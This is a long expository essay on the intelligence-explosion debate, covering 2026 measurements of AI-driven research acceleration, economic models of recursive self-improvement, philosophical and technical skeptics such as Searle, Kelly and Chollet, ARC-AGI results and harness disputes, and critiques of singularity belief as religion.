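People also disagree about how much a productivity boost speeds up overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require a boost roughly ten times as large as the one it then observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that making researchers work about 40 times as fast would far more than double the pace. The answer depends on how much of the work is thinking and coding and how much is waiting for experiments.

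### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI measures how often its agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) succeed at research tasks of different lengths. In September 2026 the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

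This measure reflects research more closely than a count of code does, but OpenAI defines both the tasks and what counts as success. If a result counts as a success even though a person rescued it, the success rate overstates what the system can do alone. The rate can also understate progress if researchers give harder work to better models, since it can then stay flat while the models improve.

### Epoch's capability index

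The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, into one number. It measures the models that research produces, so it does not depend on anyone's opinion of who did the work. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data to September 2026, found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, so progress on this measure stayed at about the same pace after speeding up.

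*METR Time Horizons* notes that a second measure, METR's time horizon, sped up at about the same time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes half the time. AI systems did little AI research in early 2024, so something else must have caused most of that acceleration, and a faster pace is not in itself evidence of a feedback loop. The time horizon has also become hard to use. By mid-2026 Anthropic could report only that Claude Mythos Preview had reached "at least" 16 hours, close to the most METR could measure without new tasks.

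Epoch's index can mislead if companies train their models for the tests, and it usually leaves out unreleased models. Nobody knows how much research ability one more point represents, so the research ability that matters for the feedback loop could be accelerating while the index rises by a steady 14 points a year.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which the nonprofit published on November 5, 2026. For the assessment, METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. According to the conclusions Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times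 that rate.

METR based the estimate partly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without the additional help from AI.

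That 80% is a judgement, since nobody can rerun the year without AI. METR also thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. The 1.9 depends on choices made in the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) had raised the opposite possibility, that the company optimises more for its internal tests. According to Infobae, METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

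Unreleased models account for much of the difference between METR's result and the public record. Mowshowitz grants that a person looking only at released models could see one jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), written in May, treated Mythos as a single data point that an unusually large training run might explain. METR's later finding about compute weakens that explanation, and the newer internal models make it less likely that Mythos was a single lucky jump.

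Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

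Anthropic's earlier public statements give some reason to prefer METR's account to the company's own. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

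### The skeptical readings

In September 2026, before METR reported, Ramez Naam argued in a guest post for Noahpinion, the blog of the economics writer Noah Smith, that no intelligence explosion was imminent. Smith summarises four of Naam's arguments: OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of research; each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before; further acceleration will need exponentially more money and computing power; and the overall rate of progress had not yet risen.

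METR's result counts against the last argument, at least for one company, but hardly affects the others, since AI assistants can double a team's pace without completing any long project alone. Naam developed the point about diminishing returns in a September post, *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, and in October addressed the idea that a million AI agents working in parallel could make up for them. He thinks parallel research also has diminishing returns.

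According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it required more research spending than the last. They also estimated a model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Thorstad described the same pattern for semiconductors. Rising costs are compatible with METR's evidence of a faster pace. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that more contributors work in parallel and share their results, and that progress accelerates if this outweighs the extra effort.

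What matters is whether the loop could keep accelerating if nobody added people or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate this. They call such a process a "self-sustaining acceleration", and derive a condition for it from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The condition is

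(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capabilities) × (response of capabilities to better algorithms) > 1

The first term, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, including the computing power that researchers use. It falls if ideas become harder to find. The second term measures how much a more capable model adds to research effort, which here includes work by machines. The third measures how much algorithmic gains add to the next model's capability. A product of the three terms above 1 corresponds to r above 1 in the simple growth model, where the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

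Cunningham and colleagues calculated from the available data that the feedback from better AI to AI research would sustain itself only if each additional point on Epoch's index made that research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated that the actual gain since coding agents appeared was 9% per point. Over a year in which the index rises 15 points, that gain would make research 3.6 times as productive, while the threshold requires about eight times. They concluded that the feedback had not yet reached the threshold, but that it had been getting stronger and might pass it soon.

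The calculation relies on limited data. Published estimates of annual progress in algorithms range from a factor of 1.5, at small scale, to a factor of ten, and there are no public figures for how much computing power the companies devote to AI systems that do research. The 9% also comes from reported gains in engineers' productivity, the kind of evidence that misled the developers METR studied in 2025. But even an exact figure would not contradict METR's report, which concerns how fast Anthropic is moving as its inputs grow, while Cunningham, who also works at METR, and his co-authors ask whether progress would accelerate without that growth.

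They also describe how an acceleration could stop. Software that already uses a chip at half its possible efficiency can at most double that efficiency, however capable the AI rewriting it. If AI improves one part of the training process and people must improve another, the human part eventually limits overall progress. Either limit would produce a "growth spurt" instead of an explosion. AI might also become very good at narrow tasks with quick feedback, such as optimising code, while improving slowly at the broad skills that affect the economy. METR's own result covers only well-specified tasks, so it does not rule this out.

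### Patel's comparison with mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the limits on what AI can automate to disappear soon. In the passages that Smith quotes, he recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics. He argues that models improve fastest at tasks where they can practise thousands of times and check the answers, and that AI research is such a task. He estimates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

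Mowshowitz has continued to find evidence in mathematics. In late November, he reported in *AI #196* (2026) that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic had since cut the machine-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

The comparison is weakest where checking a result takes a lot of computing. A computer can check a formal proof, but a new way of training models may need many experiments to show whether it works, and some methods succeed only in small models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Fifty times as much thinking would not produce fifty times as much progress if the ideas had to be tested on the same number of chips. Patel's side can answer that better researchers would design experiments that need less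 computing. METR also saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this finding and had changed its mind about several bottlenecks during the investigation.

A September 2026 paper by more than twenty researchers was more guarded. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, it gives tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Automating such projects would answer Naam's objection about short tasks, but not the objections about computing power and diminishing returns.

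### Results that would favour each side

A sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress across several developers, with good evidence that AI caused it, would be strong evidence that the feedback is real and would refute skeptics who expect AI to add little to its own development. It would not by itself show an intelligence explosion, because the pace could double once and then stay constant. Evidence of an explosion would have to show the pace continuing to rise as the models improve, preferably during a period when spending and computing power grow no faster than before.

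| Measurement | Would favour an intelligence explosion | Would favour the skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress across developers | Doubles because of AI, then keeps rising | Stays near its trend since 2024, or returns to it after a spurt |
| Research productivity per point on Epoch's index | Rises above about 15% and stays there | Stays near 9%, or falls as easy improvements run out |
| Long research projects | AI completes them reliably without rescue | Success depends on people at every length beyond a few hours |
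| Computing power | Progress keeps accelerating when its growth slows | Progress slows with it |

The last test may happen unplanned, since shortages of electricity or capital could slow the growth of computing power. Better public data would help with all four tests. In November OpenAI published data on how its models' perplexity had fallen over time during pretraining, the first stage of training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Mowshowitz reports that the company asked others to do the same and proposed the measure as a way to pace AI development. Perplexity is harder to dispute than a staff poll, but it cannot show how much of the improvement came from AI.

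### Smith's objection

After setting out this debate in November 2026, Smith argued that it may matter less than both sides assume. He agrees that a sudden leap to godlike machines would be enormously important. But he writes that if some level of capability sets off an intelligence explosion, slower progress will still reach that level. Halving the pace might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks only a complete halt would prevent the explosion and, like Vinge, does not believe a halt is possible.

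This argument assumes a threshold that arrives with little warning. If feedback strengthens gradually, as METR's and Cunningham's estimates suggest, a slower pace would give people more time to notice problems and respond at every stage. Smith replies that safety research could not keep up with a true explosion in any case. If so, the value of a few extra years would depend on what people could achieve before the explosion began.

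Smith's second argument is harder for skeptics to use. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. If progress just continues at this pace, he expects machines to surpass people in most fields within fairly few years. Proving that the feedback loop is weak would therefore not prove that machines will stay below human level.

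Smith also doubts that a smooth rise in capability will produce a smooth rise in economic output. He argues that firms adopt a technology once it becomes useful enough, as they did with electricity, and that the gain in each place comes quickly and then ends. In *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (Noahpinion, July 2026), he had already called AI smarter than people but found that most people still commuted, worked at computers and collected a salary much as before.

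## Whether intelligence is one quantity, and whether machines can have it

The growth models represent machine intelligence as a number that can rise, and Epoch's index calculates such a number from test scores. Some skeptics reject this starting point. John Searle argued that running a program cannot produce a mind. The technology writer Kevin Kelly denies that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. François Chollet holds that intelligence depends too heavily on a body, a culture and surroundings to increase explosively on its own. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Kelly, for instance, has no doubt that machines think in their own ways.

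### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes, follows the rules and passes out other symbols, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Yet he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either. He later set the argument out in steps:

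1. Programs are rules for handling symbols by their form (syntax).
2. Minds have thoughts that are about something (semantics).
3. Syntax alone is not enough to produce semantics.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

Most critics attack the third step. The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain a second system, whose understanding he would not share. Philosophers still disagree about this. Searle accepted that a machine could think, since he regarded the brain as a machine, but he denied that a program could be enough for thought.

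Searle's Chinese room answers every question perfectly, and for the singularity dispute this matters more than whether it understands them. His conclusion is about understanding and places no limit on performance. Good's argument requires only a machine that designs better machines, and Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

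Searle went further in a 2014 review of Bostrom's book. He argued that a computer has no beliefs or desires, so it cannot have a motive for harming anyone. This argument adds the doubtful premise that serious harm requires a motive. A chess program has no desire to win in Searle's sense, but it still picks moves that raise its chance of winning, including ones that capture an opponent's queen. Bostrom's scenarios require only this kind of behavior. Even if Searle is right that computers cannot be malicious, a capable system with a badly chosen objective would be just as dangerous.

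The argument that a program has no mind is a bigger problem for optimists about the singularity. If it is right, people who copied their brains into computers, as Kurzweil expects them to, would not survive the move, and a universe full of such machines might contain no one able to enjoy it.

### Kelly and the missing scale

Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, answered the fear of a machine takeover with five counter-claims. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, began with the claim that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

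1. Intelligence is a bundle of many different abilities.
2. No single scale ranks these bundles. A squirrel can remember the location of several thousand acorns, which no person can do, and nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin and a gorilla in order.
3. "Smarter than humans" makes sense only if such a scale exists.
4. Therefore the phrase has no meaning.

The third premise is false as it stands. If a machine beats people at every ability on the list, it also has a higher weighted average, whatever positive weights are chosen. Calling a machine superintelligent therefore requires many comparisons but not a common scale.

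Kelly anticipated something like this and doubted it for a different reason. He argued that engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so a general-purpose mind will lose to specialists. Machines as a class outdo people at every physical feat, he said, but no single machine beats an average person at all of them. This is an argument about what people can build, and evidence can count against it. Even if he is right, a company could put a thousand specialised programs behind one interface, and the combination might outperform people at everything, which may be more than Kelly wanted to allow.

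A 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and co-authors parodied Kelly's objection by arguing that "super-sized" machines are impossible. The blogger Scott Alexander retells the parody in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who makes a similar case against superintelligence. Alexander explains that size, like intelligence, has many dimensions. A snake is long but low, and a tall thin person is neither bigger nor smaller than a short fat one, so by Kelly's logic no machine could ever be larger than a human. But a cruise ship plainly is larger, because a word that is vague in close cases can still be clear in extreme ones.

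The parody refutes the claim that "smarter" is meaningless, but it does not show that intelligence resembles size in other ways. Unlike length and mass, intelligence has no agreed unit. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that an exponential curve must plot some quantity, and that without an ordering of minds this quantity cannot be intelligence. Anyone can build a score by choosing tasks and weights, but someone else can choose differently, with equal justification, and get a very different result. Kelly's objection therefore weakens claims about how fast intelligence is growing, but it does not rule out a superintelligent machine.

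Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence of exponential growth in AI itself. Kurzweil replied that AI advances in levels, and that each level requires an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms, so AI should gain levels at a linear rate. Kelly took this as an admission that only the inputs were growing exponentially. Kurzweil didn't see this as a problem because, by his count, AI had few levels left to gain before it reached human ability.

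### One factor in the scores

Kelly wrote that science had found no single scale for ranking animals' minds. Alexander replied that psychologists had found a general factor, like the one IQ tests measure in people, in rats, in primates and across animal species.

For AI models, he cites Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in benchmark scores. This factor is the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. A single sum can capture so much only because models that are good at one skill, such as grammar, trivia or programming, are usually good at the others.

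This is strong evidence against the idea that progress in AI consists of unrelated tricks. It proves less than Alexander suggests about intelligence as such, because the factor might reflect how companies build models. A developer with more chips and text improves every skill at once, just as expensive cars tend to have better brakes and better radios. The factor also covers only the tests in the table, and a skill that nobody tests, or that every model lacks, does not affect it. It ranks models only against one another, and people have a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses, so a model's score does not show how close it is to a human.

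Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that high IQ scores may go along with wider abilities in people, but not necessarily in language models. Models already score above the human average on IQ tests, yet nobody concludes from this that they can do everything an above-average person can.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to stay "strange", superhuman at some tasks and prone to surprising mistakes at others. If they are right, a silly error does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, although skeptics often cite such errors as evidence. A person who cannot recite a hundred digits of pi may still be generally intelligent.

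Alexander accepts that current models are uneven, but argues that if they keep improving, they will eventually surpass people even at the tasks the models do worst. That follows only if the models keep improving at those tasks too, and new releases do not always improve at every task. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than its predecessor on long pieces of knowledge work and worse on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts.

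### Chollet on bodies, culture and bottlenecks

Chollet wrote the software library Keras, which many researchers use to build neural networks. In November 2017 he published an essay that circulated as *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Chollet lists it on his own website as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, and the weaker title suits the argument better. It has three main premises:

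1. The ability to solve problems belongs to a brain together with a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture.
2. When one part of such a system improves, the other parts become bottlenecks.
3. Systems that improve themselves, such as science, have in practice progressed at a roughly linear pace.

He concluded that a machine working on its own "brain" would not set off an intelligence explosion, and that AI would improve as civilisation does, at about the same pace as before. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and said that children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence. He also argued that people with exceptional IQs do not take over the world. No individual has ever designed a mind greater than their own, he said, and he saw no reason why a single AI should do so.

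Yudkowsky replied within ten days, going through the essay passage by passage, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He began with Chollet's appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Most possible problems have no pattern at all, whereas the real world is full of patterns. Yudkowsky used a rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at

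(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives heads a probability of about two-thirds. It uses no prior knowledge of the coin, yet after a few hundred tosses it does almost as well as a predictor given the true bias from the start. It is therefore more general than a rule that always predicts 73%. A person is more general still, because they also notice when heads and tails alternate. Neither the rules nor the person can beat chance on a fair coin, but this is a very small disadvantage. The theorem is therefore compatible with one mind being much more general than another in a world like this one.

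For the rest of the essay, he mainly tested each argument by asking whether it would also rule out humans. Chimpanzees also depend on their bodies and surroundings, and the cleverest chimpanzee achieves little more than the others. A chimpanzee reasoning as Chollet did would conclude that no primate could walk on the Moon. People all have nearly the same brain, so the differences between them are weak evidence of what a very different brain could do.

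The comparison is a good answer to the claim that this is impossible, but a weaker answer to the claim that it would be slow. People 10,000 years ago had brains much like ours but built no rockets. Building them took thousands of years of accumulated culture, as Chollet argues.

In reply, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go in 2017 from the rules alone, by playing against itself. After three days it was far better than any person, although human players had built up their knowledge of the game over many generations. He also cited a match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of chess players who had coordinated their moves online, as evidence that many minds combine poorly and that one better mind might outdo a civilisation.

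AlphaGo Zero could practise in a perfect simulation of its problem, where every game takes a fraction of a second, but most of science has no such simulation. Kelly calls ignoring this "thinkism". He argues that cells take weeks or months to react to a drug, and that physicists a thousand times as clever would still need a particle collider. Language models complicate Chollet's first premise in another way. They depend on human culture, since they learn from its texts, but they absorb it in months rather than over a childhood.

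Yudkowsky and Chollet disagreed less about bottlenecks than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky estimated that researchers who thought a thousand times as fast might speed up progress only 50-fold, because experiments would hold them back. He noted that the world economy has grown exponentially despite every bottleneck, which contradicts Chollet's claim that no complex system grows exponentially. But he broadly agreed that recent science has advanced at a linear pace. He attributed this, without giving evidence, to bad institutions that a single AI would not have. Chollet's essay therefore gives no reason to think an intelligence explosion is impossible, but his second premise is still a serious reason to doubt a very fast one.

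### Whether current methods are the wrong path

Some critics, including François Chollet, accept that machines could match or exceed people but deny that language models will do so. On a podcast, Chollet called such models a dead end for AGI and said that OpenAI had set the field back by five to ten years, according to Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

In September 2026, Yann LeCun was still calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. He argues that a system trained on text learns too little about the physical world and cannot plan by predicting the results of its actions. He wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data and predict in abstract terms, without filling in every detail.

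LeCun has also given a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has an independent probability e of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

(1 − e)^n

If the chance of an error at each token, e, is one in a thousand, the chance of an answer with no errors is 37% for a thousand tokens and less than 0.01% for ten thousand. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that errors are permanent has not held up. Models now work for days on a single proof because they can check a step, find the mistake and go back. The argument still has some force where nothing reveals the mistake.

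Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike their training data and need to be combined with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. According to Alexander, Marcus pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander predicted in 2022 that larger models would manage it, and they did. Models are still unreliable, however. TNW reports that Astra cut the hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test from 92% to 51%, a large improvement that still leaves many invented answers. In September 2026 Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI, according to *AGI has arrived* in the Spanish newspaper Expansión.

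*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, offers modest support for the combination he recommends. Their program contains no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles that Chollet helped design, at $0.000035 a task. When they combined it with a leading neural entry in the puzzles' competition, the two together scored 31.53%, higher than either alone. General-purpose models have since scored far higher on the same kind of puzzle, at far greater cost.

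In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, called it a fallacy to believe that success at a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence. In 2025 she and her colleagues studied how models get their answers by giving several of them simple grid puzzles, each built around one concept, and asking them to state the rule they had used. When the puzzles came as text, the best models were about as accurate as people, but their stated rules relied on superficial features of the grid more often than people's did. A model that relies on such shortcuts may fail when they stop working. A defender of the models can answer that the ones tested are now old, and that a stated rule need not match the process that produced the answer.

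### Chollet's tests

Chollet built the ARC-AGI tests to measure the ability to learn something new from very little experience, which he thought language models lacked. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two to ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, and at least two solved it without training. When the test appeared in March 2025, ordinary language models scored zero and the best reasoning models scored in single digits.

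ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so blind trial and error earns a low score. The best model at launch scored about 0.5%.

In July 2026 OpenAI objected to how ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, was measuring its models. The dispute was about the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember. OpenAI explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. The model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the older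 record instead of deleting it, its model GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it with and without such settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and a Provider Adapter, which preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long records.

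| Test | Best score at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Single digits (March 2025) | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | About 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | Not in use | 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness, where it lost its reasoning after every move. A person would also play badly under that condition. Neither score is the "true" one, because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter is closer to how customers use them.

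By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% on ARC-AGI-3 for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, only two points behind those three, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap may come from the harness, but a high score on one test can still be a poor predictor of the score on another, even when a common factor puts the models in roughly the same order on both.

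### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

TNW reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era on the basis of Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but declined to call it AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most human work lacks. ARC Prize had also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

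Later reports support its caution. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) relays complaints that GPT-6.2 stops in the middle of long tasks to ask odd questions and repeats steps in loops. It also reports that the model made no progress on Artificial Analysis's coding index. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, found the model intelligent but in many ways less useful than before. These are users' impressions, but they concern the open-ended work that the games leave out.

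The results also went against ARC Prize's prediction that models would keep needing more actions than people even when they solved a game. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. In another setup, it wrote its own programs for each game, including a maze solver and a tool for predicting guards' movements. Marcus could call this a combination of neural and symbolic methods, but the language model built the symbolic part itself, contrary to what people who called such models a dead end had led others to expect.

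### Moving the goalposts

Singularity proponents complain that whenever a machine passes a test of intelligence, skeptics decide that the test never measured intelligence. Chess is the standard example. Kelly, a skeptic, admitted that "we keep redefining" AI so that it always lies in the future. Skeptics answer that no single test was ever sufficient, and ARC Prize said so in advance.

That answer is only a partial defence. Suppose a test is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. Then no system can be AGI without passing, and a pass should change a skeptic's estimate as follows:

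P(AGI | pass) = P(AGI) / P(pass)

If any AGI would pass the test, a skeptic who gave a model a 2% chance of being AGI and an 80% chance of passing should raise the first figure only to 2.5% after a pass. A skeptic who also said 2% but gave the model only a 4% chance of passing should raise it to 50%. So people who expected the pass can fairly reply that it proves little. Those who presented the test as something language models could not do made a wrong prediction, and should change their minds more than "it was never sufficient" implies.

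Skeptics can still argue that a model passed because its developer trained it on similar games, in which case a high score may reflect practice rather than a general ability to learn. ARC Prize keeps the games it uses for scoring private to reduce this risk, but it cannot stop developers from making similar games for training.

Believers have also changed their standards of comparison. In September, many people shared a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had also printed it, later pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. With both models on the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

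## Belief in the singularity described as a religion

Many critics think people believe in the singularity on faith, and they compare this belief to a religion with prophets, a day of judgment and eternal life for the saved. Luciano Floridi gave the comparison its best-known form in 2015, when he described believers and disbelievers as two churches and rejected both. Others had made the comparison before him. Some critics use it only to describe how believers talk and organise themselves, others to explain why people believe, and others as a reason to think the belief is false.

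### From a joke to a field of study

The novelist Ken MacLeod called the singularity "the Rapture for nerds" in *The Cassini Division* (1998), referring to the evangelical belief that Christ will carry the faithful to heaven before the world ends. Critics soon changed the phrase to "the rapture of the nerds", which Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used as the title of a comic novel in 2012.

Jaron Lanier made the comparison with religion seriously in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He described a creed he called "cybernetic totalism", whose followers see people, life and the universe as computation. He thought they had turned a good metaphor into a dogma, with an account of the last days in which computers would overwhelm humanity in about 2020. But his main reason for doubting the forecast was that software stays brittle and unreliable however fast the hardware becomes, an argument that doesn't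 depend on the comparison with religion.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most careful comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found the same pattern in the popular books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec as in ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Writers in both traditions divide the world into good and bad, feel trapped in the present world, and expect a perfect one in which people will have new bodies that do not decay. In the modern version, the new world is a computer, the new body is a program, and evolution takes God's place as the guarantee of a happy ending.

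Geraci's pattern fits Kurzweil much better than it fits Yudkowsky. The faithful in the ancient texts know they will win, but Yudkowsky expects everyone to die unless people change course.

Two papers in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), the edited volume Eden worked on, examined the reasons for believing in the singularity. In *Software Immortals*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot asked whether the hope of surviving death as a program is science or faith. Kurzweil holds that a person is a pattern, which a machine could copy. But a machine that can run one copy can run two, and both cannot be the original person. Philosophers had long discussed this problem in debates about the resurrection of the dead.

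Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello wrote the other paper, *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic*. A fideist believes without relying on evidence or proof. They compared the singularity with the miracles of Christianity, since both are momentous events that nobody alive has observed. They found neither a sound deductive argument for the singularity nor adequate evidence, and concluded that its believers are fideists. They added that this does not show the singularity will not happen. Their conclusion depends on the arguments available in 2012, and a critic who repeats it now also has to address the measurements of AI research made since 2024.

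### Floridi's two churches

Floridi published *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* in a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association in spring 2015. He complained that philosophers love dichotomies and that the debate about AI had become one. He placed believers in "true AI", meaning machines like HAL 9000 in the film *2001*, on one side and mockingly called them the Church of Singularitarians. Yudkowsky had called himself and his allies Singularitarians in earnest in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000).

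He ascribed three dogmas to them:

1. Some form of artificial superintelligence is likely to appear in the foreseeable future.
2. Humanity runs a major risk of being dominated by it.
3. The present generation has a primary duty to prevent the singularity or to make sure that it is benign.

He saw in these a struggle between good and evil, the urgency of a last chance, and a promise of salvation. He also said that believers prefer dates near enough to cause worry but too distant for anyone to prove them wrong in their lifetime.

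The second and third dogmas Floridi lists describe Bostrom and Yudkowsky well. Kurzweil accepts the first, but he expects people to merge with the machines and looks forward to it. Yet Floridi spent much of his argument on exponential curves, which matter far more to Kurzweil than to Bostrom or Yudkowsky, so he was attacking a combination of views that few people hold.

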